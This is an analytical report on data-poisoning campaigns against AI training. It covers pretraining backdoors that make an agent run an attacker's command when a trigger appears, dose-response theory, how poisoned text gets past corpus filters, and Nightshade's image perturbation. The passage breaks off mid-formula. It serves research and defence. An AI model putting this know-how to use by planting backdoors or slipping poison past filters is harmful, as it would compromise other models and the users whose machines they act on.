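Poisoning pretraining data can also teach a model complex behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus so that an agent would run an attacker's command on the user's machine when a trigger appeared. After post-training, their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so in 92.7 per cent of test cases with the more effective of two types of trigger. The rate was 51.9 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion. These figures slightly overstate the attack's reliability, because a case counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. With the less effective trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 per cent.

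Their poison came to about 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250-document runs. They also tried much smaller shares, and the attack still had some success on the largest model when one token in 200,000 was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens in total. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. It adds to the evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor.

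Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of backdoors and don't know whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also acknowledge that their main runs didn't establish whether a backdoor would last through realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes this kind of poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for leaking data.

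Campaigners pay much less attention to the finding that backdoored models do about as well as clean ones on general tests. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model with the original on eight standard tests of language, reasoning and general knowledge. The largest drop was one percentage point, and the poisoned model did slightly better on several tests. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. This is ideal for a secret attacker, but it is also evidence that a few hundred documents don't make a model worse for everyone.

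### Damage without a trigger

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked the campaigners' question more directly: how much worse does a model get at ordinary text as the poison share rises? They trained pairs of models, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, with the same design, training schedule and number of tokens. Then they tested both on clean text and calculated the relative rise in perplexity, which we can call *D*:

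*D* = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If the clean model scores 20 and the poisoned one 21, *D* is 0.05, a 5 per cent loss. Across their experiments *D* roughly followed a power law,

*D* ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

where *ε* is the poison share in tokens, and *C* and the exponent *a* are numbers fitted to the results. The exponent controls how quickly dilution helps. If *a* is 1, a tenth of the share does a tenth of the damage. If *a* is 2, a tenth of the share does a hundredth of the damage, and if *a* is a half, it does about a third.

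The models were small, with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, and were trained on 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion tokens. The exponent began near 1. As training went on, it rose above 1 in the larger models, so dilution became more effective, and fell towards 0 in the smaller ones, so the share mattered less and less. By the end of the planned training, both *a* and *C* were higher for larger models. If that trend continues, larger models would be harmed more than smaller ones when poison is plentiful and less when it is very scarce.

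Suppose that making 1 per cent of a corpus poison raises perplexity by 2 per cent. That starting point is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The campaign whose 1,000 pages make up one token in 10 million of a 10-trillion-token corpus has a share 100,000 times smaller than 1 per cent. With an exponent of 1, the rise in perplexity is also 100,000 times smaller, or 0.00002 per cent. With an exponent of 1.5, it is less than a millionth of 1 per cent. Even with an exponent of a half, which favours the campaign, it is about 0.006 per cent. To get the full 2 per cent, the campaign would need 100 billion tokens in the corpus, or 100 million such pages.

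The shape of this law is a bit surprising, and Halder and colleagues spend most of their paper on it. A simple argument predicts an exponent of 2, because the damage from a small shift away from a model's best setting grows with the square of the shift. Suppose a model has a single parameter, and its error is half the squared distance from the best value, which is 0 for clean text and 1 for poison. If a share *ε* of the data is poison, training settles at *ε*, and the error on clean text is *ε*²/2. With 1 per cent poison, the parameter moves a hundredth of the way towards the best value for poison, and the damage is a ten-thousandth of what pure poison would do.

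Real training is evidently less simple. The researchers attribute this to the many rare things in language. In their mathematical model, a task has many separate parts, each learned from its own examples. When every part has plenty of clean examples, they outweigh the poison, which does little harm. When each part has only a few, a single poisoned example can ruin the part it affects, and the total damage depends on how many parts are affected. In one case they work out, the exponent is 1 with ample data and a half with scarce data.

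They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis and warn that the power law may not hold at the extremely small shares a protest would produce. The scarce-data exponent is one reason to work the example above with an exponent of one half as well as 1.

Their poison also differed from a protester's. It consisted of chats in which a fixed trigger came before random text or text in French. A model can learn to link such text to the trigger and behave almost normally without it. Buggy code with no trigger might do more harm per token because the model has no cue to treat it differently. But even if poison without a trigger were 100 times as harmful, the 1,000-page campaign would, with an exponent of 1, raise perplexity by only 0.002 per cent, and no developer would notice.

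### Why a rare trigger needs so few examples

Whether a backdoor works seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents, while general degradation seems to depend on their share. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) helps explain the difference. It studies a rather different kind of protest, in which people coordinate changes to their own data to influence a company's algorithm. Freelancers might do this to get a platform to rank them well. The participants add a signal to their data, such as an unusual formatting detail in a résumé, and pair it with the label they want. They succeed if the company's model gives that label to anyone whose data carries the signal.

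If a model fits its data as well as possible, whether it learns the participants' label depends only on the training examples that contain the signal, however many billions of others there are. The poisoned examples all favour the participants' label. The clean ones favour some other label by a margin *G*, which is 1 if they all have that label and 0 if they favour neither label. The model will choose the participants' label when the number of poisoned examples exceeds *G* times the number of clean ones.

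Let *α* be the poisoned fraction of the data and *r* the fraction of clean data that happens to contain the signal. Adding up the cases in which the clean examples could win gives a guarantee for the success rate *S*:

*S* ≥ 1 − *G* × *r* × (1 − *α*) / *α*

This form assumes that the company's model fits its data as well as possible. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, an odd phrase occurs naturally in 10 of them, and those 10 all point the other way, so *G* is 1. Then 100 poisoned documents guarantee 90 per cent success. If the company adds another 90 billion documents and none of them contains the phrase, 100 is still enough. If the new documents contain the phrase at the same rate as the old ones, it occurs naturally in 100 documents and the participants need 1,000 poisoned ones.

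Whether the number or the share matters therefore depends on how the amount of competing clean text changes as the corpus grows. An extremely rare trigger has almost no competing text, however much the developer collects, so a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. Poison aimed at ordinary code or prose faces more competing text in a larger corpus, so the amount of poison has to grow at the same rate. In the extreme case, every document counts as carrying the signal, and *r* is 1. If clean text then favours the right answer by 90 per cent to 10, *G* is 0.8, and the poisoned share has to exceed 44 per cent before the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

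Language models complicate this a little because they sometimes produce unlikely answers. If 1 per cent of the examples of some programming task contain the same bug, a model that copies the data faithfully will write the bug about 1 per cent of the time. Untriggered poison can therefore do some harm long before the poisoned answer becomes the most likely one. But that harm is roughly proportional to the share of poisoned examples, which fits an exponent near 1.

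The theory also underestimates how many poisoned documents are needed when nobody else uses the trigger. In that case *r* is 0 and the formula guarantees success with a single poisoned document, but the 100-document runs failed. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, and they learn by small adjustments that need repetition. The theory can explain why the required number stays flat as the corpus grows, but only experiments can establish that number.

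Hardt and colleagues tested their predictions on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a small language model that tagged each résumé with skills. Across more than 2,000 training runs, fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success when participants could change both the résumé and its label. When they could change only the résumé, they needed a few hundred. Scrambling the labels of some of the other résumés weakened the competing patterns and reduced the number of participants needed. Someone who writes a whole web page is closer to the easier case, because they control both the trigger and the text that follows it.

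All of this assumes that the participants are trying to change the model in the same way. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups and concludes that their choice of targets matters as well as their size. *Sync or Sink* (2025) adds a penalty for each group whose data carries another group's signal but pairs it with something else. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives guarantees for finite datasets, including when a fixed number of participants split into equal groups. Splitting weakens the attack even if the groups don't interfere with each other. A thousand documents divided equally among ten triggers provide 100 for each, the number that failed at every model size in the pretraining experiment.

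Developers can also use differential privacy, a training technique that limits the influence of any single example. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) applies the same theory to models trained this way, which are harder for a group to influence. But the technique also limits what a model can learn from honest examples.

### When clean data helps the poison

In the theory above, clean data without the trigger does not weaken a backdoor, but in some fine-tuning experiments it has made the backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) named this effect after the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it more powerful.

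Their main experiment relies on the fact that a language model can pick up a trait from training data written by another copy of the same original model, even when the data seems unrelated to the trait. The researchers told an open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A copy trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. With Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate rose from 0 to 98.7 per cent.

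Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German either, so extra training time doesn't explain this. The effect also appeared without number lists. In another experiment, the poisoned examples used obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. When the models trained on 600 of these alone, at most 10 per cent of their answers to prompts with the trigger sounded like a person from the nineteenth century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9 per cent for one model and 77.3 per cent for the other. They also found the effect in a small program that recognises handwritten digits.

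Clarke and colleagues explain it as a problem of assigning credit. The trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the trait. Training favours the explanation that needs the smallest change, which tends to be the task. The model then links German with writing lists of numbers, so the trigger has no effect in an ordinary conversation. Clean lists without German rule out that explanation, and the model links German with the name instead.

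They express this in a simple formula for the fraction of the trait that the model shows when it meets the trigger:

fraction = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*b* + *q* × *N*))

Here *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *b* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the researchers' illustrative values of *b* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives about 3 per cent with no clean data and 76 per cent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, near the measured 0 and 72 per cent. More clean data can't push the fraction above 1/(1 + *c*/*P*), so an attack with too little poison fails whatever else is in the dataset.

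The effect appeared only when the poisoned examples had a trigger that the clean ones lacked. When the researchers removed the names, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced the number lists, no German answers appeared, although some general datasets had a weak effect in an experiment on misbehaviour. Qwen needed about 500 poisoned examples, even alongside 100,000 clean ones.

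The effect is also unlikely to help web protesters because it reverses at very low shares. Once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Pythia's full training run had 143,000 batches, so 250 poisoned documents spread across it would appear in fewer than one batch in 500. Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining. Apart from the digit program, they used two small models, nearly always with a fine-tuning method that changes only a small set of added parameters. The German backdoor didn't form with a different training algorithm.

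The result weakens the sceptics' argument about proxy models, at least for backdoors. Poisoned examples of this sort look harmless when a developer tests them alone, and the backdoor appears only after the developer combines them with the rest of the dataset.

### What the campaigns publish instead

Poison Fountain's buggy programs share no trigger, so each bug competes with all the correct code for similar tasks. If, for illustration, a tenth of a 10-trillion-token corpus is code, the campaign would need 10 billion tokens, or ten million files of 1,000 tokens, to make 1 per cent of that code faulty. Human programmers have always published buggy code too, and it hasn't stopped models from becoming good at programming.

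The 250-document experiment therefore tested a different kind of attack from the one Poison Fountain is attempting. If the project's files happened to share a recognisable feature, a model might learn to write bad code after that feature, and a few hundred files might be enough. But that would be a backdoor, so people whose prompts lacked the feature would get normal code. The feature would also make the files easy for the developer to find.

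ShieldFont has the same problem. Any damage from its altered sentences would depend on their share of the text.

It is harder to tell whether the number or the share matters for the false stories on r/poisonAI, because none of these experiments tested that kind of belief manipulation. In terms of the theory of collective action, the subject's name acts rather like a trigger, except that ordinary users type it. This helps explain why obscure subjects should be easier to poison than famous ones. It also suggests that a modest number of pages telling the same story about an invented person might be enough however large the corpus is, while the number needed for a president would grow with the corpus.

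So campaigners can fairly cite the 250-document result against the claim that the web is too big to poison, but only for backdoors. None of these studies trained a model on faulty code without a trigger. The nearest evidence, from Halder and colleagues, suggests that the amount of such code needed would grow with the corpus.

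## How much protest material could reach a training corpus

To compare a protest with the 250 documents that planted a backdoor, or with the far larger amounts that general degradation seems to require, we need to know how big current corpora are and what fraction of the protesters' pages gets into them. Several developers have published their corpus sizes. There is less evidence on the fraction that gets in, and it comes mainly from two 2026 papers, one a simulation and the other a search for real protest material in a public web archive.

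### The size of current corpora

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish corpus sizes for their best models, so these figures come from developers who let anyone download theirs. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Moonshot AI reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, is unusually detailed. The company pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion were unique because it repeated some of the material it valued most. English web pages made up 35 per cent of the total, web pages in other languages 5 per cent, code 35 per cent, and science, engineering and mathematics 24 per cent.

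Motif 3, another large model, was trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens (*Motif 3*, 2026). Its developers counted with their own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and estimate that other tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. Smaller models use much less text. The two Metis-1.6 models in *Think Twice* (2026) were trained on about 805 billion tokens, and the model in *OPEN-1B* (2026) on 450 billion, roughly four-fifths of them from the web.

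If a large corpus has roughly 15 trillion tokens, the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment, which came to about 420,000 tokens, would make up one token in 36 million. To make up 1 per cent of the corpus, protesters would need 150 billion tokens, or about 90 million documents of the same length. If the 45,000 or so followers of r/poisonAI shared the work equally, each would have to get about 2,000 documents past the filters.

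Much of a training corpus is also older than the campaigns. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) counts 240 trillion tokens of web text that Common Crawl collected before 2023, and developers still use that text. The newest material in Motif 3's corpus dates from March 2026, so it overlaps with the organised campaigns by three months at most. OPEN-1B came out in September 2026, eight months after Poison Fountain's launch, but its web pages come from two public datasets, one ending before 2023 and the other in mid-2025, so they cannot include anything Poison Fountain has served.

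### What a web page has to get through

Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages from commercial suppliers and Common Crawl. It extracted the text with its own software and removed exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. It then sorted these by subject and processed each subject separately. The table shows how many trillions of tokens remained after each later step, excluding non-English pages.

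| Subject | Before | Near-copies removed | Rule-based filters | Quality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 |
| Science and engineering | 6.9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Code | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 (not used) |
| All | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 |

About 9 per cent of the text survived. The first filter removes only near-copies, so it would not stop a protester's page that is unlike any other. After that filter, about 14 per cent of general English text survived, as did about 39 per cent of text on pages about code. These are averages for ordinary pages, and poisoned pages could survive more or less often. Still, the volunteer's buggy programming tutorial would face less strict filters than an invented news story.

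The rule-based filters use measurable features of a page, such as its length. To choose them, Reflection AI had a language model score thousands of sample pages for quality, then searched for simple rules that removed a lot of low-scoring text and little high-scoring text. Its staff checked what each rule would remove before adopting it. The quality classifier, a small model that Reflection AI trained on another language model's judgements, then ranked the remaining English pages, and only the top 45 per cent of that text was kept. Those pages appeared about one and a half times each in training on average, so a poisoned page that ranked highly might appear more than once.

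Files from public code repositories go through a different process from web pages. Reflection AI dropped files that were oversized, automatically generated, under restrictive licences, or full of repetitive or unreadable data, and kept only one copy of any duplicated file. Neither process includes running code or checking facts.

The amount of protest material that gets through depends a lot on whose filters the developer uses. Reflection AI tested two widely used public quality classifiers, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's, and its own on a small set of difficult pages whose quality was obvious to a person. It measured how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one, where guessing would score 50 per cent. DCLM's scored 65 per cent, FineWeb-Edu's 52 per cent and Reflection AI's 91 per cent. The company chose the pages itself, which may have favoured its own classifier, but the result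 supports the sceptics' belief that private filters are much better than public ones. However, the test measured how well the classifiers recognise quality, and Poison Fountain's pages are meant to look like good ones, so a better classifier may still let them through.

A more capable filter might check each page for errors. Zhang and colleagues tried this with six language models. Three researchers had marked the errors in 322 documents from Poison Fountain, and they agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The models' agreement with the researchers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The models did worst on errors apparent only from the whole document, such as a program that does the reverse of what it should. None of the six was among the strongest models available. A stronger one would probably catch more errors, but a developer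 would have to run it over trillions of tokens.

The filters may also become looser. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* trained small models repeatedly on random samples of Common Crawl of up to 10 billion tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. This is an extreme case, because repeated training on such a small sample quickly uses up the good text. Reflection AI found a milder effect. In its tests, small models did best with only the top three of 20 quality tiers, while the largest did best with six. It kept nine for Beam itself.

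Developers have most reason to loosen their filters for technical writing. Reflection AI found that one standard set of public rules would have removed between 80 and 88 per cent of the mathematical, scientific and code-related web text it wanted to keep, so it wrote different rules for those subjects. Poison Fountain's prose is mostly written as technical documentation, so looser filters would presumably let more of it through.

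Many developers do little filtering of their own. About 70 per cent of Motif 3's corpus came from Nemotron, a set of public data releases by the chipmaker Nvidia, with some extra filtering. OPEN-1B's developers relied on the filters that the makers of four public datasets had already applied, and added three simple ones. They didn't remove duplicates across the datasets. A protester's page could therefore reach the training data of many models if it gets into a popular dataset, and none of them if the dataset's makers reject it.

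### Rewritten, synthetic and licensed data

Besides web pages in their original wording, some developers train on pages that a language model has rewritten in cleaner prose, and some train on new text that a model has written from scratch. Motif 3's corpus contains synthetic examples, as does the one described in *EngGPT2* (2026). Protesters can't directly change text that a model generates, though errors in that model's own training data might carry over.

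*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of rewriting on about 1,200 poisoned pages that had already passed an open set of filters. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what was left of the poison.

Gibberish with a trigger, similar to the poison in the 250-document experiment, survived in 1.2 per cent of the pages. In pages meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful text survived 70 per cent of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7 per cent of the time. Claims that one company or product was better than a rival survived in 65.3 per cent of pages.

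Rewriting removes nearly all gibberish poison, the kind that otherwise needs the fewest documents. If a developer rewrote every page and discarded the originals, about 21,000 gibberish documents would have to pass the filters for 250 to survive rewriting. For product claims, the number would be fewer than 400. The rewriting model was following the researchers' instructions when it kept the false claims, since a good paraphrase of a false claim is still false. The invented stories on r/poisonAI would probably survive about as well as the product claims. Graf and colleagues didn't test faulty code, and it's hard to guess whether a model would copy a planted bug or correct it without comment.

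Licensed data is safer to the extent that the seller checks it. EngGPT2's developers used some datasets under restricted agreements, including one from Nvidia, and added a filter to keep copyrighted material out. But a licence doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. For example, Google pays for Reddit's posts, and Reddit hosts r/poisonAI. However, the posts arrive with labels, so Google could exclude the whole subreddit with a single rule.

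### An estimate for planted comments

When Anthropic reported the backdoor experiment, it argued that the result was of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty had always been getting particular pages into a developer's training data. Graf and colleagues tried to quantify that difficulty for someone who leaves comments on other people's web pages, estimating the probability of inclusion in three stages.

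In a sample of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. Researchers then took saved copies of such pages and replaced the existing comments with their own, which averaged about 37 words. Standard software for extracting a page's main text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

Filtering removed most of what remained. The researchers used the filters behind Dolma 3, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8 per cent passed the general rules, 40.4 per cent of those passed the tests for English, and 47.1 per cent of those passed the quality classifier. That leaves 5.5 per cent. The whole calculation is

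0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent, but the three stages multiply to 0.13.) At that rate, someone who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages picked at random from the crawl.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has nowhere to comment. A comment that does get posted has about a 4 per cent chance of inclusion, so 250 inclusions would take about 6,300 posted comments. The figure of 190,000 therefore overstates the difficulty for a person who can see whether a page takes comments. But a 37-word comment contains far less poisoned text than a typical document in the backdoor experiment, and nobody has shown that 250 comments would have the same effect as those 250 documents.

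The planted comments apparently had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for pages with planted ones. One short comment barely changes a filter's score for a whole page, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. This may also explain why the researchers saw no significant gain when they had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

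The 0.13 per cent figure has several weaknesses. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live websites, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. They counted any page with comments as open to the attacker, but in a larger sample only about 23 per cent of such pages accepted comments without an account. They tested one open set of filters, while the makers of frontier models use private ones. They also started from pages that a crawler had already saved, so they didn't measure whether a crawler would visit a volunteer's new website.

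Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. For a protest of realistic size, the number of pages it can reach is more useful than this comparison, which would matter if someone commented on every page in the crawl that allows comments.

They also looked at advertisements, which companies can buy on thousands of sites at once. None of the more than one million advertising slots in the archive contained a text advertisement, because the archive saves pages before the advertisements load. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser and still found no text written by an advertiser. An advertisement can therefore reach millions of people without text crawlers collecting its message.

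### Protest material in a public archive

Zhang and colleagues searched for material that protesters had published. They collected 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit posts and comments and narrowed them to eight public sites whose generated pages a crawler could reach. They then checked every page Common Crawl had saved from those sites between January and June 2026.

The archive held 564 distinct documents of generated material from three of the eight sites. Of these, 495 came from the demonstration site for Nepenthes, a trap that wastes crawlers' time with an endless maze of pages. Another 55 came from a trap a blogger built, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain's own server.

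The other five sites contributed no protest material. One blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved the page without it. A third returned only a "too many requests" error, and a fourth served normal blog posts. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, a website that an independent volunteer had connected to Poison Fountain.

The count leaves out two sites belonging to the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap, because no Reddit post had disclosed them. Common Crawl saved 4,353 distinct documents from these sites. But Iocaine's output is mostly strings of words, titles and links, and at most 3.8 per cent of it passed any of the three sets of public text filters the researchers tried.

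C4's filters passed 50.8 per cent of Poison Fountain's prose, FineWeb's passed 13 per cent and DCLM's passed 0.1 per cent. To get 250 of these documents into a corpus, a campaign would need crawlers to save about 500 pages with C4's filters, 1,900 with FineWeb's and 250,000 with DCLM's. Volunteers cannot know which of these filters is closest to a frontier developer's.

Poison Fountain's prose passes the filters less often than real English web pages do, clearly so under FineWeb and slightly under C4. It does better than a random sample from Common Crawl, of which 8.7 per cent passed FineWeb's filters and 15.3 per cent passed C4's, but only 28.1 per cent of that sample was in English, and these filters keep only English. Among the English pages, the pass rates work out at roughly 31 and 54 per cent. Nearly all the removals of Poison Fountain's prose came from one rule about the form of the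 text, not its errors, and that rule removes genuine technical documentation even more often.

The form of a page also affected whether the blogger's trap passed filtering. FineWeb's filters passed 69 per cent of the trap's pages, although the text was computer-generated nonsense. Zhang and colleagues built their own version of the trap and changed one feature of the layout or wording at a time. Depending on the change, between none and 92 per cent of the pages passed FineWeb's filters.

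Poison Fountain's code is the only kind of protest material with a high pass rate. The filters for StarCoder2, an open coding model, let through 93.6 per cent of it, compared with 95 per cent of ordinary files from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. The 93.6 per cent figure applies only if someone uploads the code to a repository, because StarCoder2's developers took their files from repositories. Poison Fountain serves its code to crawlers as web pages, which would have to pass the text filters instead.

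The three researchers found at least one error in 68 per cent of the documents they read, so roughly a third of Poison Fountain's material may also be harmless.

On a generous estimate, a developer using all six crawls would end up with about 100 documents from the three disclosed sites. This assumes that all 14 Poison Fountain documents and all 55 of the blogger's pages get through, and that the Nepenthes pages pass at about 6 per cent, the highest rate the researchers measured. Most of the documents would be incoherent text with no common message, and the ones from Poison Fountain would each contain different errors.

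Zhang and colleagues found one page of protest material in FineWeb, a finished public dataset. Common Crawl had saved 53 Nepenthes pages in 2025, early enough that they could have been included in the released version. The researchers searched two of the crawls in FineWeb, with more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had saved 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls, and one was in the dataset, which is close to the 3 per cent the researchers had predicted from their own tests of the filters.

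Protest material could also reach a training corpus through AI companies' own crawlers, and the companies don't publish what those crawlers save. Poison Fountain volunteers set their websites to send poison only to visitors that look like certain crawlers, so an AI company's crawler could get faulty code from a site where Common Crawl got the normal page. Common Crawl's archive would not reveal this. The 14 documents are therefore good evidence that the project has barely touched the most widely used public source, but weaker evidence about private ones.

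### A terabyte a day

Poison Fountain's supporters reportedly want to serve crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. A token of English is about four bytes, so this would be about 250 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the project would in theory serve as many tokens as 1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token corpus in about 14 hours, and as many as the whole corpus every two months.

The amount of text these sites serve is a poor guide to how much reaches a corpus, though, because the crawler's operator decides how much to take. Without a limit, a crawler would stay on an endless site forever. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine, and it found more than four new addresses for every page it requested. When they stopped it after 1,500 requests, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit. On a comparable site with real text, the crawler had seen everything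 after 395 requests. Sensible operators therefore limit how many pages they take from one site, but the AI companies don't publish their limits. Common Crawl saved 511 pages in six months from Nepenthes, another endless maze.

Deduplication also limits how much protest material reaches a corpus. The blogger's trap reused a small set of pages under many addresses, so 179 saved pages contained only 55 different documents. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, and all 14 of its saved pages were different. But a volunteer whose site stores one response and keeps serving it will contribute only one document, however many terabytes the site sends.

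As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 websites take part, an AI company's crawler takes at most 10,000 poisoned pages from each, a page has 1,000 tokens, and 13 per cent of the pages pass the filters, as Poison Fountain's prose did with FineWeb's. The corpus then gains 130,000 documents, or 130 million tokens. That is far more than 250 documents, but they share no trigger, and they make up only about 0.0009 per cent of 15 trillion tokens. Reaching 1 per cent would take more than a thousand times as much. Serving ten times as many pages from the same 100 sites wouldn't increase the total, because the crawler has already reached its limit, but recruiting ten times as many sites would.

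### How many people take part

Nobody has published a count of the websites that serve Poison Fountain's material. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who read 465 Reddit threads about nine anti-AI tools. Someone claimed to have used a tool in 57 of the threads, including about 12 of the 45 on Poison Fountain. Some users may have exaggerated, but the threads will also miss sites, so the real number of sites could be well above 12. It would have to be several orders of magnitude higher to degrade a model's general performance.

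Far more site owners try to keep crawlers out than feed them poison. Zhang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that more than a million of its customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. They also cite a finding that over 28 per cent of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a public dataset of web text, became fully off limits between 2023 and 2024. Blocking might help the poisoners slightly, because each honest site that blocks crawlers raises poison's share of the text that can still be collected. The effect will be small as long as so few sites are poisoned.

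The Reddit group r/poisonAI has many more followers, and its members sometimes agree on a story. Dellinger (2026) reports in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that one of their favourites had become the false story that US Vice President JD Vance died from rabies. But the posts are all in one place and carry the group's name, so a filter could exclude them by web address. The general rules in Graf and colleagues' filters already included lists of addresses to exclude.

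### When the platform objects

Protesters who publish on someone else's platform also depend on its owner, as some Stack Overflow users found out. Programmers had answered one another's questions on the site for free since 2008. In May 2024 the company announced a partnership that would give OpenAI access to those answers, and some users tried to delete theirs or replace them with useless text.

Stack Overflow contributors who tried to remove their answers in protest had little success. The site generally doesn't let people delete an answer that the person asking has accepted. One user who couldn't delete his most popular answers replaced them with a protest message. He reported that moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. The site keeps every earlier version of a post, so undoing an edit takes a few seconds. Contributors also publish under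 a Creative Commons licence that they can't withdraw, so they had no obvious legal way to take their answers back.

Even if the edits had stayed up, they would have had little effect on the copies of Stack Overflow that AI developers already had. They could have affected only later collections, and a company with direct access to the site could have asked for an older version. The protest did get press attention, and some people stopped contributing, which deprives AI developers of new answers whatever moderators do. Reddit, by contrast, has left r/poisonAI alone as satire, so its invented stories can still be collected unless Reddit removes them, though a developer could filter them out.

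## Image generators and Nightshade

Protesters who publish faulty code would need an enormous amount of it to compete with all the correct code in the corpus. Illustrators have an easier target because an altered picture of a dragon competes mainly with other pictures of dragons, and even a very large collection may contain relatively few of those.

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Most are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise added to pictures during training, using the caption as a clue to what is underneath. After enough pictures captioned "dragon", the word steers the model towards wings and scales. Pictures of teapots do little to strengthen or weaken that link, however many the developer collects. The effect of poisoning on "dragon" therefore depends mainly on the poisoned share of the dragon pictures. A campaign too small to notice in the whole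 dataset could still supply a fair part of them.

Dragons have more clean competition than a backdoor's trigger, which almost nobody else writes, but far less than ordinary code.

### Concept sparsity

Shan and colleagues, who made Nightshade, call this weakness concept sparsity. They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of about 600 million captioned pictures. It contains the pictures from a larger collection, LAION-5B, that a program predicted people would find attractive.

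The researchers measured each concept's frequency in two ways. Word frequency is the share of pictures whose captions contain the word. Semantic frequency also includes pictures whose captions mean something similar, so a caption about a wyvern could count towards "dragon". More than 92 per cent of the concepts they examined had a word frequency below 0.04 per cent, or 240,000 pictures.

The two counts can differ a lot. The word "portrait" appeared in 0.17 per cent of captions, but 3.28 per cent of the pictures were related to portraits. The figures for "alien" were closer, at 0.0087 and 0.012 per cent. Semantic frequency is the better guide to how hard a concept is to poison, because a model also learns about portraits from pictures whose captions only mention a face.

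### How Nightshade changes what a picture teaches

The simplest way to poison an image model is to publish pictures with the wrong captions, such as cats labelled as dogs. Shan and colleagues found that this works with several hundred pictures of a concept, but a program that compares pictures with their captions can catch many of the mismatches. Nightshade leaves the caption correct and changes what the model learns from the picture.

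Suppose an artist wants to protect a picture of a dog, and the tool's chosen target is a cat. Nightshade first has an image generator draw a typical cat, which serves as an anchor. It then adjusts the pixels of the dog picture with the help of a feature extractor, a program that turns a picture into the list of numbers an image model works with. If *x* is the dog picture, *a* the anchor, *δ* the change to the pixels and *F* the feature extractor, the tool looks for the *δ* that makes

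distance between *F*(*x* + *δ*) and *F*(*a*)

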